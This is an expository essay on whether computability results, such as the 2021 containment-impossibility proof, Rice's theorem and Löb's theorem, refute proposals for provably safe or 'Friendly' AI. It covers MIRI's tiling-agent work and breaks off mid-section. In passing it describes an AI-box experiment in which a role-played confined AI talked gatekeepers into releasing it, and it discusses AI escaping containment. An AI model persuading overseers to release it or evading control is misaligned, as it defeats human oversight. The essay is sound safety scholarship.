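# Does anyone propose provably safe AI in the sense that uncontrollability proofs refute?

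## What the impossibility proofs rule out

Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. Over the past decade, several papers have applied that result to AI safety, proving that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Some of their authors conclude that humans could never control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. During the same period, other researchers proposed AI designs that they called "provably beneficial" or "provably safe". The proofs and the proposals conflict only if some proposal promised what the proofs show to be impossible, and it is far from obvious that any did.

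Current arguments still use the proofs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the best known of them, from 2021, to support the claim that alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) is "not solvable". Großmann grants that results about verification describe worst cases and do not cover every restricted system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably".

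### Decision problems, checkers and certificates

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each input in a set, such as whether a whole number is prime. An algorithm solves the problem if it always stops and always gives the right answer. If no algorithm does, the problem is undecidable. Only a problem with infinitely many inputs can be undecidable. For any finite set of inputs, a correct table of answers exists, and a program that looks up answers in that table is an algorithm that solves the problem, even if nobody knows which table is correct.

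The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. Suppose a program, Halt, always answered correctly. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses Halt to determine whether P stops when given its own text as input. Contrary then loops for ever if P stops, and stops if P loops. When run on its own text, Contrary stops if and only if it doesn't stop, so Halt cannot exist. Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but programmers can still prove that a particular program halts, and they do so all the time.

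In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning the relation between their inputs and outputs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that every such property is undecidable over all programs. For example, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program accepts any input at all, whether it accepts exactly one (as a password checker should), or whether two programs stop on the same inputs. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written.

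The proofs rule out a general safety test, an algorithm that, for every program and every input, stops and correctly reports whether running the program on that input will cause harm. Such a test would have to be both sound, meaning it never approves an unsafe program, and complete, meaning it approves every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

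Engineers who want proofs about real software mostly don't look for such a test. In formal verification, they prove that one particular system meets a precisely stated requirement. The proof serves as a certificate, which a simple procedure can check line by line and always finish checking, because the proof is finite. Finding a certificate may take any amount of ingenuity, and a given proof system contains none for some safe programs.

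### The proof of 2021

The argument became famous through an article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. They then define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and lets it go ahead if the answer is FALSE. The proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

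1. Take any program T and any input I for it. T is a bare computation with no connection to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that takes the pair (T, I), runs T on I, and afterwards runs HarmHumans(), an explicit routine that does harm in a finite time.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops on I. So it harms humans exactly when T stops.
4. If Harm existed, one could apply it to HaltHarm with the input (T, I) and read off whether T stops on I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

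The argument is short and correct. It assumes an exact definition of harm, so even someone who had settled every ethical dispute about what counts as harm could not build Harm. The authors also claim that any solution would have to simulate the run of R on D in isolation. The proof does not use this claim, and it isn't true of checkers in general. For example, if a program contains no instruction for sending data, a checker can determine that it sends none without simulating anything.

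The theorem covers all programs, whereas a superintelligence would be a single program. Assumption 2 of the paper is meant to close that gap. It requires that R be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (that is, to run any program), that D include every input such a machine could take, and that R's language contain at least one operation that harms humans. From this the paper derives Corollary 3, which states that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

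Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The result needs the second half of that definition. Without it, a strategy that blocks every run would prevent all harm by R and would decide nothing about halting. They picture this option as an AI shut inside a Faraday cage, and object that it gives up the benefits for which people would build the AI. That is a fair objection to useless AI, but it means that the corollary concerns safety and permissiveness together, while the title mentions only containment.

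The authors also concede that approximate methods remain open. In the best case, they write, people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This gives away quite a lot. An error rate lumps together two kinds of mistake, approving a harmful machine and refusing a harmless one, and nothing in the theorem stops a designer from making all the mistakes refusals. (It is also unclear what the rate would be a rate of, since there are infinitely many programs and the authors don't specify how to weight them.)

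Alfonseca and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of recognising busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine, the simplest mathematical model of a computer, that writes the largest possible number of symbols for a machine of its size before stopping. Recognising busy beavers is undecidable in general. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the question can be solved for any fixed number of states, but the complexity of the algorithm required grows without bound as the number of states increases. When they wrote, the five-state case was open. The best known candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about forty irregular machines would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, confirmed with a computer-checked proof that the candidate was the five-state busy beaver, although the general problem remains undecidable.

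### Chosen programs and arbitrary ones

Press coverage presented the paper as a refutation of the possibility of safe complex AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied in February 2021. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* accepts the paper's theorem and traces its core to Rice's theorem, but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. It argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write programs in ways that make them easier to verify, and people have used such methods to guarantee that an operating system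 is correctly implemented.

CSER's reply also rejects Assumption 2, or at least denies that it must hold. A machine could surpass humans at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary code as subroutines, and its designers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, but people have reasons for the procedures they choose to follow. The reply ends by conceding that the absence of a theorem against prediction does not make prediction feasible, and that complex programs may well have consequences nobody intended.

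Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They note that formal verification applies only to highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, and assert that such restrictions "cannot be useful" for containing a superintelligence. The sentence was already in the first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They argue that superintelligent machines use Turing-complete programming languages (languages that can express any computation), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as input. They think problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change require these capabilities.

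The point about languages doesn't support the conclusion, because a Turing-complete language can express simple programs, such as one that prints a line and stops, as well as programs that defy analysis. Writing a system in such a language therefore doesn't make that system unverifiable. The point about sensors and world-sized inputs is better, but it is a claim about how hard the engineering would be. Nobody has proved that a useful system must fall outside every class that engineers can verify, and the paper doesn't attempt to.

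CSER's distinction needs some repair as well. Take one fixed program, an interpreter that reads any code a user types in and runs it, and suppose that HarmHumans() is among the instructions it can carry out. The question is no longer about arbitrary programs. There is one program, perhaps a few pages long. Still, no algorithm can sort its inputs into harmful and harmless ones, because an input can have the form "run T on I, then do harm", and sorting inputs of that form would solve the halting problem. HaltHarm in the 2021 proof is a fixed program of just this kind, and only its input varies. So it is not enough to choose the program if the chosen program will then run anything. (The blanket question, whether the interpreter is safe on every input, does have an easy answer, namely no: a single line of input suffices to do harm.)

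If HarmHumans() is deleted from the instruction set and nothing else changes, the interpreter can still carry out every possible computation, and the halting problem for its inputs is still undecidable. But it is easy to prove safe, because no instruction does harm and so no run does. The ability to run any program is therefore an obstacle to proving safety only when combined with a harmful operation, which is why Assumption 2 has to include both.

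Another option is to keep the operation and add a guard that stops the interpreter whenever the next instruction is HarmHumans(). If that instruction is the only way to do harm, the guard prevents all harm, leaves harmless runs unchanged, and never has to predict whether a program halts. The 2021 proof concerns a verdict reached before the run begins, so it doesn't cover a mechanism that intervenes during the run. Großmann, however, describes the result as showing that one cannot decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm.

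None of this makes real systems safe, because real-world harm does not come as a labelled instruction. A program that can only print text can still do damage through the person who reads it. CSER's machine declines to run arbitrary code, but AI agents that write and run code are now ordinary products. The interpreter is the better model for those agents, and any guarantee has to come from limits on what the code can access.

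### Where Rice's theorem stops

Besides their direct proof, Alfonseca and colleagues offer a shorter argument from Rice's theorem, which they state as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, with "harm humans" as an instance. That statement is too broad. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the counterexample of having exactly n states, a non-trivial property of machines that can be decided by counting the states.

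Fox's repair is to separate a machine's behaviour from its construction. A trait is any set of machines. It is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, every other machine that computes the same function has it too. Otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, but it doesn't apply to syntactic traits, which can be decidable or undecidable. For example, "has an even number of states" is decidable, but "has an even number of states and halts on every input" is undecidable, since one can add an idle state to any machine without changing what it does. As a partial criterion, Fox proves that a trait is undecidable if it consists of a semantic core and only finitely many other machines. Fox also proves that any non-trivial trait that limits running time is syntactic, because one can always slow a program down without changing its output.

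Applying this to containment gives an objection to the 2021 paper. Fox defines a contained machine as one that gives away no dangerous information, either in its output or while computing. A machine could write a secret onto its tape, erase it, and then behave exactly like some harmless machine. The two machines would compute the same function, but anyone watching the first machine's tape could read the secret. Containment in this sense is therefore syntactic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, and Fox concludes that its decidability remains open.

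Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but I doubt that the objection touches the main result, and the reason is simple to state.

Theorem 1 constructs HaltHarm directly instead of using Rice's theorem. The same construction works for Fox's contained machines, provided that T can run without leaking anything, because the combined machine then leaks a secret exactly when T halts. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable, but the evidence offered is a set of role-playing experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, typing as a confined AI, persuaded his human gatekeepers to release him in three of five trials. Those results are worrying evidence about gatekeepers but have little to do with computability.

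A designer can choose a structural requirement strong enough to imply good behaviour, such as the absence of any instruction that opens a network connection, and a checker can confirm it from the code. The checker is sound but incomplete, because every program that passes behaves well but some harmless programs fail. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that structural properties are decidable but objects that safety is about what a system does, not its source code. That is true of safety itself, but a structural property can still be a sufficient condition for it.

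### The standard, and who is supposed to have promised it

Alfonseca and colleagues direct their argument at the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorts methods of control into two classes in *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what the AI can do: confining it, making it depend on rewards, running it on inferior hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes its goals, for example by programming in ethical principles or giving it a procedure for choosing better ones. None of these methods is a test of whether an arbitrary program is harmful, and Bostrom did not promise that they would work. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves report that he discusses the methods' weaknesses at length and argues that even minimal channels of communication rule out a full guarantee. They introduce the general safety test in a thought experiment of their own, in which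 experts examine a perfectly confined superintelligence and have to decide whether to let it out.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider addresses the same two classes of method and defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that this is unattainable and recommends managing risk with a small but non-zero error rate, which is roughly where many safety researchers start.

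Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sets the most demanding standard of safety. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that we can hope only for safer AI, never "100% safe AI", and that safer AI is not enough where human extinction is at stake. The preprint, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020), says that for existential impacts there is "no such thing as partial safety". Both versions deliberately consider the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable, and both grant that people can verify a simple system, such as a tic-tac-toe program, from its source code. Yampolskiy also reads the 2021 theorem more narrowly than many who cite it, saying that it solves the containment question "only for arbitrary programs".

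Yampolskiy's own proof considers an AI given the order "Disobey!" Obeying this order means disobeying, so the AI fails to follow an order whatever it does, and he concludes that explicit control is impossible. This shows that no agent can carry out every order, including contradictory ones. It does not show that the agent will hurt anyone, and Yampolskiy himself regards a machine that follows orders to the letter as undesirable. A second argument is that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. But a safety guarantee does not require predicting decisions, since the interpreter without a harmful instruction is safe whatever it computes.

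Much of the remaining argument depends on who bears the burden of proof. Yampolskiy places it on those who think the control problem is solvable, and says that ideally they should supply a constructive proof but so far have supplied none. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to build something dangerous, but it doesn't show that control is impossible, because a problem can be solvable even if nobody has proved that it is.

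The preprint names the optimists, and their claims are modest. Yudkowsky thought that a "Friendly AI" should be possible in principle and, with difficulty, in practice. The researcher Tobias Baumann put the probability of a narrow kind of alignment at about 90 percent, or about 80 percent after allowing for the views of others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considered solving the safety problem well enough to move forward "feasible but not easy". Paul Christiano observed that failure to solve alignment so far is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter pointed out that designers have the advantage of choosing the machine's goals. Yampolskiy correctly complains that none of them offers a proof. But they don't offer a 100 percent guarantee or a test for all programs either, and think only that somebody can probably build a system that behaves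 well.

The 2022 version even quotes a disclaimer from Luke Muehlhauser, who warned as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, that phrases such as "provable safety" and "provable friendliness" do not mean complete guarantees, since errors in the formal reasoning are always possible. The title of MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) makes the same point. Thirteen years later, Großmann interprets MIRI's demand that AI development stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem as presupposing a permanent solution. Perhaps it does, but a permanent solution for the systems people actually build would still be much less than a general safety test.

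### Five ways to promise less

A general safety test covers every program, correctly identifies both safe and unsafe ones, checks for harm itself, allows no chance of error and has no time limit. A guarantee can be narrower in any of these ways, and most real ones are narrower in several.

1. A chosen program. The guarantee covers one program, or a family of programs, that engineers wrote with a proof in mind. The reduction from halting has no grip here unless the chosen program runs arbitrary code and can also do harm, as HaltHarm does.

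2. A one-sided verdict. The checker is sound but may refuse safe programs or answer "don't know". This escapes the 2021 proof even with every program in scope. If the checker refuses HaltHarm on some input (T, I), the refusal reveals nothing about whether T stops. The price is usefulness, and how high it is depends on how many good programs the checker turns away.

3. A formal property in place of harm. The guarantee is that the program never writes outside its own memory, say, or never sends a message without approval. This removes the need to define harm, but over all programs it does not by itself restore decidability: replace HarmHumans() with an unapproved message and the proof goes through as before. It helps where the property is structural in Fox's sense, or where the guarantee is narrower in some other way too. It also leaves open whether the property keeps anybody safe.

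4. A probability bound. The guarantee is that harm has at most a stated probability, given certain assumptions about the system and its surroundings. This differs from the error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues concede, which counts a tester's mistakes. Here again the change is not enough alone. An ordinary deterministic program on a fixed input does harm with probability zero or one, so an algorithm that could always tell whether the probability lies below one half would be a general safety test. An algorithm that only has to supply an upper bound, however loose, faces no such obstacle.

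5. A finite horizon. The guarantee covers the first N steps of a run, or the next hour or year. If harm is an instruction in the program, a checker can settle this for every program and input by simulating N steps and looking, although for large N the simulation may take longer than anyone can wait. If harm is an effect in the world, the checker also needs a description of how the world responds, and an action inside the horizon may do its damage after the horizon has passed.

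## Early MIRI: proofs for an AI that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, were asking for mathematical proof that an AI is safe in the early 2000s, well before anyone published the papers that call such proof impossible. Yudkowsky wanted a proof about one deliberately designed AI, showing what it tries to do and that it would keep trying to do the same thing however often it rewrote its own code. The impossibility proofs do not rule this out. The serious mathematical difficulty came instead from Löb's theorem, published in 1955, and MIRI's own researchers drew attention to it.

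### What Yudkowsky asked for

The best early statement of the programme is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) uses "Friendly AI" both for the knowledge people would need to build a powerful AI with chosen motivations and for an AI built with that knowledge.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky accepts the fact on which the impossibility proofs rest. Citing Rice, he writes that nobody can predict whether an arbitrary computational system computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, he explains, because they stick to designs they understand. He compares them to civil engineers, who only have to design one bridge that they can show will carry 30-ton vehicles, not predict whether an arbitrary structure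 would. They can calculate that the bridge will hold at least 30 tons without working out its exact limit, which might be 50.

So from the outset, the chapter aims for less than a general safety test. It considers only a chosen design, and it accepts a method that underrates some designs as long as it never overrates one. Yudkowsky then says that the task in AI is to bring about one particular powerful system "whose beneficial effects can legitimately be asserted", not to make predictions for "an arbitrary individual AI design".

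Taken alone, that last phrase is a strong promise, since beneficial effects happen in the outside world. Elsewhere Yudkowsky was more careful about the limits of proof. In May 2004 Metaqualia (2004), a pseudonymous member of the SL4 mailing list, reposted a chat log from the thread "A conversation on Friendliness" and added a paraphrase after almost every remark. In the log, a participant called James wonders whether a correct starting state for the AI is "even generally decidable", which is close to the later objection from Rice's theorem. Yudkowsky proposes starting with an invariant, a precisely stated condition that has to stay true, and building a process that obeys it "deductively (not probabilistically)". Part of the invariant would be that any new version the process builds of itself also provably obeys the invariant.

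Yudkowsky then says that a proof can maintain an invariant only over the parts of reality that the AI controls almost deterministically, "such as your own transistors", because the AI's actions have uncertain effects on the outside world. He adds that for redundant parts that each fail occasionally, the approach generalises to extremely low probabilities of failure. Metaqualia drops the distinction between the chip and the world, and paraphrases the plan as building a system that will "necessarily and deterministically arrive to that goal". Yudkowsky hadn't promised that outcome.

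Yudkowsky also says in the log that the tough part is finding the right invariant. Suppose the invariant leads a young AI to produce smiling humans by doing things that make people happy. A far more capable version could satisfy the same invariant by covering the universe with tiny smiley faces, and no step of the proof would be wrong. A proof about the code protects only against what the 2006 chapter calls technical failure, where the AI doesn't work as its builders think it does. It doesn't protect against the chapter's other kind, philosophical failure, where the AI works as intended but the builders intended the wrong thing.

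In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) put the same limit at the top of their list of key ideas. They write that nobody can guarantee the final outcome of an agent's interaction with its environment, but that people may be able to guarantee what the agent is trying to do, given what it knows. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Inspecting Deep Blue could never have established that it would win, but it might have established that the program searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

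In the same year, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, summarised the idea of a provably Friendly AI in a blog post, *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010). Yudkowsky objected in a comment that Goertzel was attacking a straw man. The proof Yudkowsky had in mind "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". It would concern the AI's cognitive processes, and would show roughly that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and will preserve this whole property as it modifies itself. Goertzel revised the post and introduced the terms "internally" Friendly, for an AI with this property, and "physically" Friendly, for one that does good in the world.

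Goertzel still doubted that anyone could get from a proof of internal Friendliness to a proof of physical Friendliness. He imagined aliens who annihilate any planet that gives rise to a being with an IQ above 1000. An internally Friendly AI that crossed that threshold would still get everyone killed. He added that even a proof of physical Friendliness would hold only relative to the physics of its day, much as someone in the 1800s could have "proved" nuclear weapons impossible. He is right on both counts. His points show that "provably Friendly" doesn't mean things are certain to turn out well, but they don't count against the internal proof that Yudkowsky described.

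Nor did Yudkowsky promise that anybody would succeed. The 2006 chapter allows that there are plausible reasons why Friendly AI might be humanly impossible, and considers it more likely that the problem is solvable but that no one will get around to solving it in time. What he objects to is a declaration of impossibility in advance, since such a claim covers every possible design and a single counterexample would refute it. (Yampolskiy quotes this passage with approval, although he reaches the opposite conclusion.)

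### A million rewrites

People get by without proofs of correctness for most software. Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because a sufficiently able AI could improve its own code, and the improved version could improve itself again. He and his colleagues suppose that an AI might have to make a million code changes in a row without any of them having catastrophic effects.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, and that these chances are independent. The probability that a million rewrites all go well is

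(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

So the AI will probably end up with goals that nobody chose. After ten million rewrites, the chance that its original goals are intact is about 1 in 22,000. For the goals to have a 99 percent chance of surviving a million rewrites, the failure rate per rewrite has to be about one in 100 million. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low. An engineer would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident of it, and the AI would keep changing during the tests.

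Formal proof can keep most of the risk from accumulating over many rewrites, even though it doesn't make every step certain. If each rewrite comes with a proof and the same small checker examines them all, most of what can still go wrong is common to all the rewrites. The axioms might be false, the checker might have a bug, or the designers might have chosen a bad property to prove. If there is a one percent chance of some such flaw, the risk from that source is about one percent whether the AI rewrites itself a thousand times or a billion times. Random hardware faults are an exception because they recur, and the usual remedy is redundancy. This is a good argument for proof, even for someone who thinks the proof itself might well be mistaken.

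Yudkowsky took his model from chip design. In the 2006 chapter, he describes how engineers verified a chip with 155 million transistors. A human chose the intermediate steps of the proof, a theorem prover filled in the formal details, and a simple verifier checked every line. A theorem prover could not do the whole job because the search for a proof grows exponentially. Engineers could not do it all by hand because people make mistakes in long proofs. He says a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. An AI that could both invent designs and check them in this way might keep its goals stable through a great many self-modifications.

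Michael Wilson, who directed research at a company called Bitphase AI, made the compounding argument on another mailing list, saying that any real uncertainty that compounds from one self-modification to the next would soon make a theory of Friendliness useless. But he also wrote that if a fully formal approach turned out to be impossibly difficult, researchers might have to settle for some form of probabilistic verification, and that even provable Friendliness should come with many layers of redundancy "just to be sure".

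The argument has weaknesses. The figure of a million is only an illustration, and the chances of failure need not be independent. A careful AI might also test a change, find a fault and undo it. Yudkowsky and colleagues partly answer the last objection. An agent whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again, but if a rewrite damages its goals, it may no longer have a reason to undo it. Their example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI with good goals has the same reason to refuse a bad rewrite, provided it can correctly foresee what the rewrite would do. Foreseeing this is the hard part, and they wanted proofs for it.

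An AI that writes and runs new code resembles the interpreter whose inputs, because of the halting problem, no algorithm can sort into harmful and harmless. But the AI doesn't have to sort all its possible rewrites. It can reject any rewrite that doesn't come with a proof of safety. If the safety of a proposed rewrite depends on whether an obscure program halts, and nobody has a proof either way, the AI refuses it, even though the rewrite may be safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that Yudkowsky cites as a related notion, follows a similar rule, rewriting itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite will serve its goals better.

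### Legg's argument from incompleteness

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published an early impossibility argument against this programme in a blog post titled "Unprovability of Friendly AI". In June of that year he had published a paper on a related question, whether there can be an elegant theory of prediction that works for everything. Legg (2006) shows that powerful prediction algorithms exist but are necessarily complex, and that beyond a moderate level of complexity any attempt to analyse them runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem. By that theorem, every consistent formal theory containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

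1. Take any predictor p, a program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next digit. Now define a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of p's guess. The predictor gets every digit wrong, yet a program only slightly longer than p can generate the sequence.
2. It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence that an n-bit program can generate must itself take roughly n bits or more to describe.
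3. Suppose that some formal theory could prove, for a large n, that a particular p has this ability. One could then write a program that searches through all the proofs in the theory, stops at the first one of this kind, and prints the predictor named in it.
4. That search program is short. It contains the axioms, the search procedure and the number n, and writing down n takes far fewer than n bits. So it would be a short description of p, which step 2 rules out. Beyond some value of n, therefore, the theory proves no statement of this kind, even though such predictors exist.

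Legg's result is stronger than Rice's theorem in one respect. An engineer can get around Rice's theorem by choosing a program that can be analysed, but Legg's result applies to every predictor above the threshold, however carefully it was designed.

Legg's blog post tried to extend this kind of limit to Friendliness. The economics and science blogger Artir revived the question in 2016, in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*. A commenter named jsevillamol reconstructed the main argument as follows. To prove that an AI is both powerful and safe, one has to prove that it is powerful. Incompleteness prevents this for sufficiently powerful AIs, so nobody can prove that a powerful AI is safe. Artir reported that Legg's sketch "wasn't solid" but thought that somebody might still find a similar proof that worked.

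The commenter replies that a safety proof can assume the AI is powerful, so the theorem to aim for is "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe". For example, if one of Legg's predictors is strong enough, nobody can prove that it will learn all the sequences it does learn, but it is easy to prove that the same program prints only zeros and ones. The commenter also points to theorems by MIRI researchers about idealised agents more powerful than any physical computer. In one of them, such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each player can read the other's source code, and the researchers prove that the agent cooperates with an equivalent copy of itself.

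Artir answered that he still saw a big gap between results about simple agents in simple games and a proof of Friendliness for a full artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. That seems right, and nobody has closed the gap since. But that means only that researchers haven't found such a proof, while Legg's argument was supposed to show that none is possible. His result is a problem for a proof that an AI will succeed in making the world better, because success requires competence, and incompleteness limits what we can prove about competence. Yudkowsky proposed to prove only that the AI would try to make the world better, given its beliefs, which could be true even if the AI predicted poorly.

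(Artir had a separate argument that proofs would be futile, namely that somebody else could always build a superintelligence without one. That could be true even if proving Friendliness were easy. He later added a note to say that he had become more optimistic.)

Yudkowsky had already given the other reply to arguments of this kind with his bridge example. Testing an arbitrary AI is a different job from building one to be provable, and his view of other people's AI projects shows that he had the second job in mind. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that he never "held out much hope" of approaching a random AGI project thirty years later and giving its staff results that would make their AI safe. He thought they would need to have worked with an extreme level of concern from the ground up. Someone who believed in a general safety test would have been more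 hopeful, since the project could run the test on its finished system.

### The Löbian obstacle

The programme's worst mathematical problem appeared when MIRI tried to write down how an AI would approve its own successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to one agent building another like itself, which builds another, in a repeating pattern. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for help with the problem, defines a set of properties as tiling if any self-modification is guaranteed to leave them unchanged when both the old agent and the new one have them.

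An AI that replaces itself with something smarter cannot predict everything the new version will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. It has to approve the new version on general grounds, for instance because the new version will act only on sound reasoning. MIRI called this problem Vingean reflection, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on how hard it is to foresee what smarter minds will do.

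The trouble is that formal theories are very limited in what they can prove about their own reliability. Let T be a formal theory strong enough to reason about proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 states:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T can already prove. The proof of this result uses a self-referential sentence.

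1. Let L be a sentence that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting these two together gives φ. All of this reasoning is available inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption T proves □φ → φ. Hence T proves □L → φ.
4. But that is just L again. So T proves L, therefore proves □L, and therefore proves φ.

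If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

Suppose agent A looks after a reactor and performs an action x only if T proves "if x, then the reactor never overheats". A can hand over to agent B, which is faster and more inventive but follows the same rule with the same theory T. A reads B's code and can prove that B will do x only if T proves that x is safe. To approve the handover, A has to get from "T proves that x is safe" to "x is safe", whichever x B may choose. But by Löb's theorem, T supplies that step only for actions that T already proves safe. If B could choose from only three known actions, A could check all three. If B is going to act in situations that A has never considered, A can't check every action and would have to turn B down, even if B were a perfect copy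 of A.

This problem concerns two specific programs, A and B, rather than the sorting of arbitrary programs. A human who accepts that T proves only truths can show in a few lines that both are safe, but A can't reach that conclusion within T. A therefore rejects a safe successor rather than approving a dangerous one, which immediately makes A less useful. The danger comes when a designer tries to fix this by giving A the missing step as an axiom. If A's theory assumes that everything it proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it proves every statement, including that any action is safe.

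Engineers usually verify software differently, by analysing the code in detail or by dividing its possible states into a finite number of groups and checking every transition between them. An AI could do the same if it built only successors that are easy to analyse, and for one or two generations this is probably the better method. It is less convincing for the millionth version, which the 999,999th will design using principles that the first doesn't understand. The first AI can't check that design line by line. It can only argue that each version builds only what it has proved safe, and Löb's theorem blocks this argument.

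Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked at several ways round the obstacle.

**Descending trust.** Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, because no theory has to assume that its own proofs are correct. But each successor has to use weaker mathematics than its predecessor, a drawback that *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also notes, and an agent that reasons in T₀ can't approve any successor. An AI that expects to rewrite itself a million times has to start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. Starting from a theory above all the numbered ones postpones the problem by one step, because the first successor has to use some numbered theory, and only finitely many rewrites can follow.

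**Parametric polymorphism.** The agents share one theory, which contains a symbol κ standing for some unspecified whole number. In simplified form, the theory has this extra axiom: if κ is greater than zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. Each agent acts only if it can prove that the reactor won't overheat during the next κ steps. A knows that B will have such a proof, and the axiom lets A conclude that B's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. The handover takes one more step, for a total of κ, so A can approve B. B can approve C in the same way, and the theory never gets weaker.

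The axiom is harmless because the theory is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom has no content, and if the theory is true for one number, it is true for the next. The agents can only prove conclusions with a time limit, such as "safe for κ steps", and the method doesn't fit a goal that can't be divided into steps like this. A human observer, however, can conclude that the reactor never overheats, because the argument holds for every value of κ.

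Some limit on self-trust may even be desirable. In a 2013 note, Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is for somebody to press a button at some time, and it trusts its successors completely. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, and decides there is no need to press it today. Every version reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

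**Probabilistic reflection.** Paul Christiano's approach, set out in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, starts from the fact that a formal system cannot define truth for its own sentences and asks whether it could instead have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. The system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P. The main condition is

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1,

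so whenever a probability lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it does. A second condition runs the other way: if the system gives any positive probability to P(φ) lying between a and b, with the bounds included, then P(φ) does lie there.

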